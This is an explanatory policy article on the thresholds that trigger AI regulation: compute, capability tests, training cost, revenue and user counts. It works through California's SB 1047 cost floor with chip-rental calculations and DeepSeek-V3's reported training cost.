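# Training cost, revenue and user counts as triggers for AI regulation

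## What a regulatory trigger does, and why lawmakers look beyond compute and test scores

A regulatory trigger is the condition in a law that decides whether the law's duties apply to a company, product or service. Most fields of regulation have them. In the United States, a business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls below the Fair Labor Standards Act's enterprise test and is exempt from its record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve scrutinizes banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) need triggers because their drafters mostly want to put costly duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting, on the few developers of the most advanced models and to exempt small projects such as a student's chatbot.

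The most common trigger in AI law is the amount of computing used to train a model. Another is the model's performance in tests. Lawmakers and scholars have also considered financial measures and user counts. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 included a minimum training cost, and the state's later law SB 53 includes a revenue threshold for developers. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed a trigger based on research spending, and the EU's AI Act lists the number of users among the factors a regulator may consider. The shortcomings of computing and test scores help explain the interest in these measures, which at first seem to have little to do with danger.

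Whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold can have large consequences. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). An amending law of July 2026 postponed many of the AI Act's other duties, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) it did not change the timetable for the largest models' systemic-risk duties.

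### Proxies and the two errors

Ideally, a law about dangerous models would be triggered by a measurement of the danger itself. Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) why nobody can measure it well yet. The technology is new, there is little historical data, and a general-purpose model could cause harm in an enormous number of ways. Any estimate therefore relies on modelling and expert judgement, which may miss the scenario that matters. So the law has to use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the danger.

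A trigger based on a proxy can cover a developer whose models are harmless, which wastes the developer's money and the regulator's time, or it can miss a developer whose models are dangerous. Lawyers call these errors overinclusion and underinclusion. Reducing both requires a better proxy, because changing the threshold mostly trades one error for the other. For example, lowering it catches more dangerous models but also covers more harmless ones.

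Even a well-chosen threshold can become outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete too, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report discussed below, Arnold and Bernardo expect AI laws to become outdated in the same way by default, and add that an outdated trigger can be too broad and too narrow at the same time.

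### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a trigger set at a stated amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler note that one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, 53,000 chips would take about ten weeks to perform 10^26 FLOP.

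California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, pose "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Compute is a practical trigger for regulation. A developer can estimate it before training starts, because renting thousands of chips requires a budget. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. With a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, which is roughly what lawmakers intended. But compute is only loosely linked to risk. It correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, which correlates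 with useful abilities, which in turn correlate with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

The main weakness of a training-compute trigger today is that much of a model's ability can come from somewhere other than a huge initial training run. One source is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Another is inference, the computing that a model performs each time someone uses it. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries it many times, often does better than one that answers at once, and developers mostly use reinforcement learning to teach models to use that extra time well. The EU's count is meant to include training after the initial run, so it covers reinforcement learning. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025)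 points out that this additional training can bring large gains with very little computing, so a model's ability can rise a great deal while the total barely changes.

The compute count excludes inference. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari found that the EU threshold, the revoked US threshold and Britain's non-statutory code attach no duty to it. Caputo had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that the shift to models that reason at the time of use would undermine the EU trigger. He based this partly on the claim that initial training runs were reaching their limits, though he acknowledged that others disputed this. Even if they are right, his objection holds as long as reasoning at the time of use is another way to reach the same abilities.

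One way to improve a compute threshold would be to count inference as well as training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, but calls it imperfect. This measure would be less convenient than training compute alone, because inference compute depends partly on a model's customers, and a developer cannot know it before release.

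Arnold and Bernardo think training compute still ranks models by capability fairly well, because for any fixed amount of inference compute, the model with more training compute tends to perform better. That is a reason to expect the largest models to be among the most capable. But they concede that a threshold on training compute alone could miss a model that falls just below it and uses a lot of compute at inference.

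Developers may also try to evade a compute threshold. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops on regulating frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), expect that strict duties tied to compute would encourage creative accounting in how developers attribute computing to each system. They compare this to American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 has led people to split large payments into smaller ones.

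### Capability triggers

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do in tests. The revoked executive order had one in its general definition, which covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The EU's AI Act formally has one too. Its test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does.

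Capabilities are more closely tied to danger than compute is, and a trigger based on them does not become outdated when someone finds a way to train equally capable models with less compute. But nobody can test a finished model until training ends, so a capability trigger cannot impose precautions on the training itself. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answer, and a poor result may mean only that the tester did not try hard enough.

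If duties depend on test results, developers have an incentive to run few tests, or weak ones, because these will reveal less and so trigger fewer duties. There is little direct evidence for this argument. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing, lists perverse incentives for low-quality audits as a question for future work. Heim and Koessler do warn that a developer might adjust its score on a particular benchmark (a standard set of test questions) to avoid regulation without making the model much less capable.

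They propose using the two triggers in sequence. Compute serves as an easy first filter. Any model above the compute threshold must be tested, and the results help decide which safeguards it needs. Developers of those models can then no longer avoid safeguards by not testing, but a small model with a dangerous ability can still go untested.

### The California report's four families

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contains the most systematic treatment of the alternatives. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Its chapter on scope describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a stated value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Bommasani and colleagues sort the quantities into four categories, each with a precedent in older law.

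| Family | Example for AI | Precedent in other law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt firms with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
| Cost-level | Compute-related cost of developing a model | The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
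| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

The Clean Air Act is a loose fit, since emissions are a plant's output, not something it spends. Revenue is a developer-level measure, training cost and training compute are cost-level, capability tests are model-level, and user counts are impact-level. Yearly research spending is partly developer-level and partly cost-level, because it is a cost of running a company rather than of making one model.

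By default, Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to pick the measure that matches the purpose of the law. If legislators want to protect start-ups, an exemption based on headcount or revenue may suit. If they fear misuse of a particular ability, they should look at test results for that ability, and if they fear disruption from wide adoption, they should look at impact. The choice also depends on when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Outside checks are a serious concern where developers decide for themselves whether a law covers them. Citing an earlier AI rule in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that such discretion may lead to widespread "null compliance".

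They are wary of developer-level properties because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might also look small by a conventional measure such as headcount. Meanwhile, a huge company in another industry could be covered when it is only trying out AI, because its size doesn't reflect its AI work. Measuring company size can therefore lead to both of the errors described above. However, their caution is about "generic" and "customary" measures of size, and the same chapter accepts revenue as a way of sparing start-ups. Their objection applies much more strongly to a revenue test used alone than to one that only narrows a compute threshold.

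Bommasani and colleagues write that training compute may still be the most attractive of the cost-level triggers, because dataset size and monetary cost are hard to calibrate across developers. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, reported this more broadly, saying that compute may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. Bommasani and colleagues note that compute can be measured by fairly authoritative methods, estimated in advance and possibly checked by outsiders. They also note that it differs greatly between, say, text and image models, that training is quickly becoming more efficient, that compute use is shifting towards inference, and that training compute doesn't show how widely people use a model. They conclude that lawmakers should not rely on compute alone, and that it works best, if at all, as a first filter. They consider test results and observed impact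 promising for managing risk but not yet practical, because it is unclear which tests to trust and developers of freely downloadable models may not know who uses their models.

Arnold and Bernardo, who work at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in their own names, had commented on the draft in April 2025. They agreed that compute combined with other measures works better than developer-level thresholds, and they wanted the report to recommend pairing compute with capability tests. They pressed hardest for a duty to update the thresholds, and said the final text of SB 1047 had included none beyond an adjustment for inflation. That was slightly overstated. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a state agency could have changed the bill's compute figures from 2027, though not its cost figures. Arnold and Bernardo also asked for four more criteria: how closely a measure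 tracks risk, how well it resists circumvention, how clearly a company can tell in advance whether it is covered, and how easily the measure adapts. The final report, published that June, still highlights only its original three criteria.

### Three questions for any measure

Two of Arnold and Bernardo's criteria, what a measure tracks and how a developer can avoid it, are a natural starting point for assessing training cost, revenue, research spending and user counts. Revenue, for instance, tracks a company's sales, and whether sales go with dangerous models has to be established case by case. Some ways of staying under a threshold also make a model less dangerous, as using less compute generally does, while others change only the developer's accounts.

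The third question is whether the measure selects developers for the risk they pose or for their ability to pay for compliance. Heim and Koessler list these as separate virtues of training compute, "risk-tracking" and "cost-tracking", because a high threshold catches both the most capable models and the developers rich enough to bear the burden. One threshold can do both as long as only rich developers can train capable models. But Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every two years. As that continues, smaller firms will be able to afford 10^26 FLOP, and the lower cost will not make their models any safer.

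## The training-cost floor in California's SB 1047

SB 1047 added a minimum training cost to the compute threshold in its definition of a "covered model". Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The governor vetoed the bill, so no developer ever had to comply with it, but its definition is precise enough to show how a cost trigger would work, and New York's legislature later passed a similar test.

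The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. Both conditions had to hold, so the cost floor could only exclude models that met the compute threshold. Developers were to make a reasonable assessment of the cost, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company that trained on its own chips would therefore use the cloud price even if its own costs were lower, and later price changes would not affect whether a model was covered. The cost excluded salaries and data, and people disagree about how much of a developer's computing counts toward it.

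The bill also based its largest fines on the price of compute. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, a violation that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety could cost a developer up to 10% of the market price of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. The maximum fine for a model of a given size would therefore have fallen as compute got cheaper.

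### The fine-tuning limb

A second part of the definition covered fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. The dollar figure was added late, in August 2024. Calvin, policy counsel for one of the bill's sponsors, described it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as permanent protection for people who build on freely downloadable models. He expected ordinary legal standards to prevent anyone from splitting one large fine-tuning job among several parties to stay under the threshold.

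Neither number has much to do with how easily fine-tuning can make a safe model dangerous. In its analysis of the June draft, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited leaked specifications, which it treated with caution, that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By comparison, it noted, OpenAI had said that fine-tuning starts to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee its model's safety against everything someone else might do with nearly a third of the original compute.

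The August amendment may also have opened a gap. The original developer kept some responsibility for "covered model derivatives", but the definition of a fine-tuned derivative repeats the words about a cost above $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a copy that somebody fine-tuned for $50,000, so that copy would be neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The committee had worried about exactly this kind of cheap fine-tuning. A court might well have treated the wording as a drafting error and read the phrase as describing only the upper limit.

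### From "or" to "and"

The bill began with a broader definition. The March 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and, through a capability trigger, any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024).

Critics worried that many models would soon pass the compute threshold and that the performance clause would gradually pull in smaller models with comparable abilities, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, responded by deleting the performance clause and adding the $100 million condition. "We're not looking to cover startups," he told a town hall, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors,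 said the definition was meant for a very small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this change "The Big Flip". He wrote that the old clause compared new models with what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024, so better training methods would have widened the law over time as smaller and smaller runs met that fixed standard. The new definition would, in his view, do the opposite, because a developer would need more compute to reach $100 million as compute got cheaper. He expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024, and concluded that the compute threshold was effectively dead.

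### Who could change the numbers

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to update the compute figures every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. It had to consider, among other things, how much compute had been used to train models already identified as likely to cause or enable a critical harm. The agency could not change the dollar figures, which were to rise only with California's consumer price index from 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the legislature itself might have to amend the law if the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved capable of critical harm.

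The agency could raise the compute threshold as far as the evidence justified. It could also lower it, but below a certain point that would have had no effect, because smaller runs would cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law anyway. Finding that point requires estimating what a run costs.

### Calculating the cost of a run

The cost of a training run under the bill's definition is roughly:

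**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly price**

Peak chip speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed a chip achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Multiplying by 3,600 converts the rate per second to a rate per hour, so the expression in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour.

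An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about 32,500 chips running for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million and SB 1047 covers the model. Below about $1.42 per chip-hour, the same run costs less than the $100 million floor and the model is not covered.

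The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. At $2 an hour, a developer that reached 57% utilisation would also spend just under $100 million. A developer might also stay below that figure by training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed here. The definition treated all integer and floating-point operations alike, so with 8-bit training the same number of operations would cost $70 million if utilisation stayed at 40%.

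This helps explain why people disagreed about the floor in 2024. Mowshowitz relied on rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100. If the $70 million estimate was for H100s, it implies a rent of about $1 per chip-hour at 40% utilisation, or about $2.50 at full speed. The A100 estimate implies about 50 cents at 40% utilisation, or $1.24 at full speed. The full-speed figures are much closer to real rents, so Clark probably left out utilisation. Including it raises the estimated cost, so a 10^26 FLOP training run was a good deal further from escaping the law than Mowshowitz thought.

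### What happened to prices in 2026

GPU rental prices mostly rose. Digital Citizen (2026) reported that the hourly price of an H100 rose from just under $2 at the start of the year to nearly $3, and that of the newer B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. By October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, data cited by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showed H100 prices up 35% since January and B200 prices up 120%. Even the A100, by then six years old, cost more to rent than in January.

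The B200 rents for more than the H100 but is much faster, so training on it is not necessarily more expensive. Assuming a peak of about 2,250 trillion FLOP per second and the same 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 31 million chip-hours. The run costs roughly $154 million at $5 an hour and $170 million at $5.50, and its cost falls below the floor if the rent is under $3.24. In January, the B200 was no cheaper per operation than an H100 at $2 an hour. By the summer, it was cheaper than an H100 at nearly $3, but more expensive than either chip had been in January.

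| Chip and hourly price in 2026 | Source of the price | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Smallest run the bill would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, about $2.00 | Digital Citizen, January | $140 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| H100, $2.74 | EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), October | $192 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| B200, $2.31 | Tunguz, early March | $71 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
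| B200, $4.95 | Tunguz, six weeks later | $153 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| B200, $5.50 | Digital Citizen, summer | $170 million | 10^26 FLOP |

The two middle rows come from an index cited by the investor Tomasz Tunguz and are inconsistent with the others. That index put the B200 at $2.31 in early March, when Digital Citizen's figures suggest a price around $5. A developer starting a run that week could have been exempt or covered, depending on which source it used. Six weeks later, the index price had more than doubled, and both sources led to the same result. A rule that depends on the price on one date gives developers certainty once training has begun, but it also rewards them for starting when prices are low.

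The meaning of "average market price" is also unclear, because identical chips rent for very different amounts. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s for as little as $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces and as much as $12.29 from the largest cloud companies. At those prices, the formula puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP anywhere between $97 million and $863 million. The low price matters little to a developer who needs 32,500 connected chips for three months, since a small marketplace is unlikely to have them. But the bill did not name a price index or specify the length or size of the contract. Published benchmarks would have helped, and S&P Global Energy has since announced daily assessments of rental prices for four Nvidia chips. However, these cover on-demand and interruptible services, and a large developer would more likely sign a long contract.

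The increase may not last. In late November, *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) cited a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's newest generation of chips by as much as 35%. A cut of that size from $5.50 an hour would bring the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run on B200s down to about $110 million. For most of 2026, though, the floor would have exempted hardly any model above 10^26 FLOP, so a compute threshold alone would have covered nearly the same models. Mowshowitz's prediction of the floor's early effect therefore looks wrong.

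### A fixed budget buys more over time

In any year, the amount of compute a dollar floor represents is the floor divided by the price per operation. Because SB 1047 required both conditions, the smallest covered run was the larger of 10^26 FLOP and the amount of compute that $100 million would buy. Over time, falling compute rents could therefore take models out of the law, but rising rents could not bring in models trained with 10^26 FLOP or less.

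Suppose that the trend Heim and Koessler cited resumes, and the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years. Starting from $140 million, the cost of 10^26 FLOP would fall below $100 million in about a year. After ten years, $100 million would buy about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the law would exempt runs more than twenty times the size of the original threshold. The inflation adjustment would raise that limit to about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP if consumer prices rose 3% a year. The adjustment keeps the budget constant in real terms, which makes sense for measuring a company's means but is unrelated to what a model can do.

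Better algorithms add to the effect. Suppose $100 million buys exactly 10^26 FLOP, and then the price of compute halves and new methods halve the compute needed for any given ability. The same budget now buys 2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train a model that would once have needed 4 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $400 million. The law would plainly have covered that model at first, but a few years later it would not cover an equally capable one.

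Cheaper chips weaken a dollar floor but not a plain compute threshold, while better algorithms weaken both. The performance clause in the March draft was meant to withstand both changes, but it would have made developers and the state argue about benchmarks. The bill's drafters chose the dollar floor, which was easier to calculate but would go out of date faster.

### Whether the floor keeps the law aimed at the frontier

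Supporters of a dollar floor can reply that this is how it should work. The leading developers' budgets grow, so a law that follows spending keeps covering the newest and most capable models, and a regulator with limited staff does not waste time on old ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought models trained with 10^26 operations might be completely harmless, and that testing them rigorously might make no sense in five years, when models a thousand times larger existed. Even Mowshowitz, who disliked the change, hoped it would make little practical difference. He argued that anyone training on $100 million of compute in 2026 would be behind somebody who had spent far more, and could have claimed an exemption under the old draft by showing that the model was no more hazardous than existing ones.

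The committee's amendments removed that exemption in June 2024, so a developer could no longer avoid the duties by showing that its model was safe enough. The bill then relied more on the training-cost floor to spare harmless models, and the floor depended only on the developer's spending, not on anything about the model itself.

The training-cost floor fits poorly with the bill's focus on absolute harm. The bill defined critical harms as mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and events of similar gravity. A model that can help a novice make a nerve agent can still do so after a larger model overtakes it. Once such a model can be trained for $99 million, the floor would exempt it from the law, even though more companies could then afford to train one, including some with less money and less experience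 of safety work than the first developer had.

If the first models with a dangerous ability are expensive, the bill would still cover them, and governments could learn from their test results what cheaper models will be able to do a few years later. This could give defenders time to improve screening for dangerous DNA orders or fix vulnerable software. That is a good reason to regulate the frontier first, but it doesn't show that later models can go without safeguards. That depends on whether defences have improved enough by then, which the dollar threshold doesn't measure.

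Exempt models could even have weakened the duties on developers of covered models. The bill did not count a harm as critical if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. A freely downloadable model below the floor was arguably such a source. If people could get dangerous instructions from it, the developer of a covered model could have argued that harm from the same instructions did not count as critical when its own model provided them.

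The floor was also largely unnecessary for keeping the law focused on frontier models. The agency could already raise the compute threshold every year if 10^26 models proved harmless, and it would have had to review the evidence first, whereas the floor depended only on price. The floor's distinct effect was to stop the agency from covering less expensive models. At October's H100 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $96 million, just under the floor. If the agency had found in 2027 that models of that size could help someone build a biological weapon, lowering the compute threshold would not have covered them. Nor could the agency have matched the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since such a run costs about $19 million at the same price. The amendment appealed to start-ups because no regulator could remove this exemption, however dangerous their models became.

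## How training cost is counted and undercounted

A law with a training-cost floor has to define which costs count, and the choice can change the total greatly. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 run from $40 million to $800 million, and both figures are defensible. SB 1047 counted only computing, priced at cloud rates, but left unclear whether that included failed runs, experiments and the computing used to produce a model's training data.

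### Rented and owned chips

Both GPT-4 figures come from work led by the research institute Epoch AI. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, priced the final training run of each model in two ways. The cloud-price method works like the calculation for SB 1047, and they normally used the hourly rent for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested from providers suggested that real prices can be well below the listed ones. The amortised method starts from the purchase price of the hardware and charges the run only for the value the hardware loses during training:

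**amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32**

The 0.32 reflects an assumption that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips appear, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A chip worth $30,000 at the start, including its share of the server and network, therefore costs about $1.10 per hour of training. Electricity is extra and averages about 9% of the combined hardware and electricity cost.

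The cloud figures were about twice as high as the amortised figures on average. Cloud rental prices also have to cover the provider's buildings, maintenance and profit, which the amortised figures leave out. For two older models, Cottier and colleagues could compare the results of both methods with information from the developers.

| Model | Cloud-price estimate | Amortised estimate | Based on developers' information |
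|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, from an open research project | $2.0 million | $0.8–0.9 million | $1.2 million |
| OPT-175B, from Meta | $1.5 million | $0.7 million | $2.0 million |

Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised method for frontier models because large developers rarely pay public cloud prices. The $1.2 million figure for BLOOM supports this recommendation, although it is itself an estimate based on the final run's share of the project's energy use. OPT-175B is evidence against it, because Meta's logbook implies a cost above even the cloud estimate. Two models are too few to show which method is more accurate.

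One advantage of using cloud prices in a legal test is that two developers that run the same job get the same figure, whatever they paid for their chips. An amortised figure would depend on how quickly a company writes down its hardware, which its accountants can influence. But with cloud prices, a company that owns its chips might reach a $100 million threshold after spending only about $50 million.

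GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million on an amortised basis, while the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The purchase price shows how much money a company needs to enter the field, but the hardware keeps most of its value after training ends, so charging the full price to one model would make little sense.

### Experiments, failed runs and staff

Developers train many models they never release. They try out designs on small versions, compare settings and restart runs that go wrong. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole project uses between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as the final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this range is thin. Meta's developers put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of the largest run, and about 63% of the computing for the BLOOM models went into smaller versions.

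For GPT-4, including this work raises the amortised hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. In the four projects that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, hardware made up 47% to 64% of the development cost, and pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29% to 49%. If GPT-4's hardware share was in that range, the whole project cost between about $140 million and $190 million. On cost alone, GPT-4 would then exceed a $100 million threshold if the law counted the whole project, but not if it counted only the final run at amortised cost.

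*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, shows some of what a final-run figure misses. The developers tested four learning rates (a setting that controls how strongly each example changes the model) for one stage after the initial training run. Each test used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the comparison took about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A full set of tests for a later stage needed only about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The developers reported elapsed time instead of a single dollar figure, partly because a figure for the initial run would leave out such work.

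Whether a law should count this work depends on the law's purpose. Spending on experiments and salaries shows how much a developer can afford, so it belongs in a test of whether the developer can pay for compliance. It is a weaker indicator of how dangerous a model is, because a failed run makes the released model more capable only through what the developer learned from it.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

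The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the best-known low training cost, $5.576 million for V3. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report says plainly that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out staff costs and the purchase of chips. This makes it a cloud-price estimate of the final run, much like the one SB 1047 would have required on a narrow reading.

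DeepSeek's chip-hour figure looks plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model with V3's size and training data should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is within roughly 10% of DeepSeek's figure. The same calculation gave a cost of $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's. Nearly all of that difference comes from the rental price, which the paper's estimate implies is around $1.16 per chip-hour.

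Applying Epoch AI's range for experiments would raise V3's computing cost to between $6.7 million and $22 million. This estimate is rough because the range comes from other companies' models and DeepSeek had already developed several of V3's techniques for earlier models. If staff made up 49% of the total, the highest share Epoch AI found in four projects, the upper figure would rise to about $44 million. That is about eight times the reported cost but less than half of SB 1047's floor.

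V3 would have fallen outside that bill anyway, because training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute threshold. This estimate uses a common approximation, which multiplies six by the number of active parameters (the adjustable values the model uses for each token) and by the number of training tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

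### Whether the figure omits a teacher model

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). A count of the student's own training leaves out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek did something similar after V3's initial training run, when it trained the model partly on worked solutions derived from an internal version of R1, its reasoning model. The $5.6 million figure for V3 may therefore seem to leave out the cost of a second large model.

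DeepSeek's papers support only part of that conclusion. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company built R1 on V3-Base, which is V3 before its final stages of training. V3's figure therefore already includes the initial run, which accounts for most of the computing behind R1. The later version of the R1 paper gives the cost of the additional training, using the same assumed rental price.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
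|---|---|---|
| V3, initial training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3, final stages | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |

If V3's teacher resembled the published R1, including the teacher's training cost would add at most about $294,000, or 5%, to the total, but neither paper identifies the internal version that DeepSeek used. If DeepSeek had built the teacher on an older model, the missing cost would include that model's initial training. V3's predecessor, V2.5, had 21 billion active parameters compared with V3's 37 billion, so adding its initial training would probably not have doubled the total.

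Other parts of the process may be missing from the table too. DeepSeek used expert models for subjects such as mathematics and code to generate much of V3's reasoning data, and training those models included hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's training used nearly 10 chip-hours per step. At that rate, the 5,000 chip-hours listed for V3's final stages would cover only about 500 steps, with nothing left for V3 itself. The expert models may have needed far fewer chip-hours per step, but the table most likely leaves their training out.

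Comparisons of R1's cost with that of other models can mislead if they leave out its base model, V3-Base. R1's additional training cost $294,000, but it depended on V3-Base, and including the base model brings the total to about $5.9 million. Similar confusion can arise over MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $0.53 million for it near V3's $5.576 million in a table of training costs. The table clearly labels the smaller sum as covering only three weeks of reinforcement learning. That sum excludes the previous stage, in which the developers trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens.

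### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends ways to measure training compute. It doesn't cover cost, but anyone writing a law that puts a dollar value on compute has to answer many of the same questions.

The guidance accepts two methods for estimating training compute: a formula based on the model's design, and a simpler hardware method that multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed. It prefers the formula for precision and suggests the hardware method mainly for a first assessment. The results can differ greatly. For V3, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the H800 matches the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the hardware method gives 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold of 10^25. But V3's developers did much of the computation with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes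 faster, and using that peak speed would give nearly twice the threshold. A cost count avoids this problem because it needs only the chip-hours and a price.

Two of the Frontier Model Forum's exclusions make more sense for compute than for cost. One covers recomputation, where a developer repeats calculations to save memory. This adds nothing to a model's abilities, but it uses chip time that the developer has to pay for, so a count based on chip-hours includes it automatically. The other covers versions that a developer discards, on the grounds that information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model". That reasoning is reasonable for a run that crashed, but weaker for a run that showed the developer which settings to use, and weaker still if the developer used the discarded model to write training data before deleting it.

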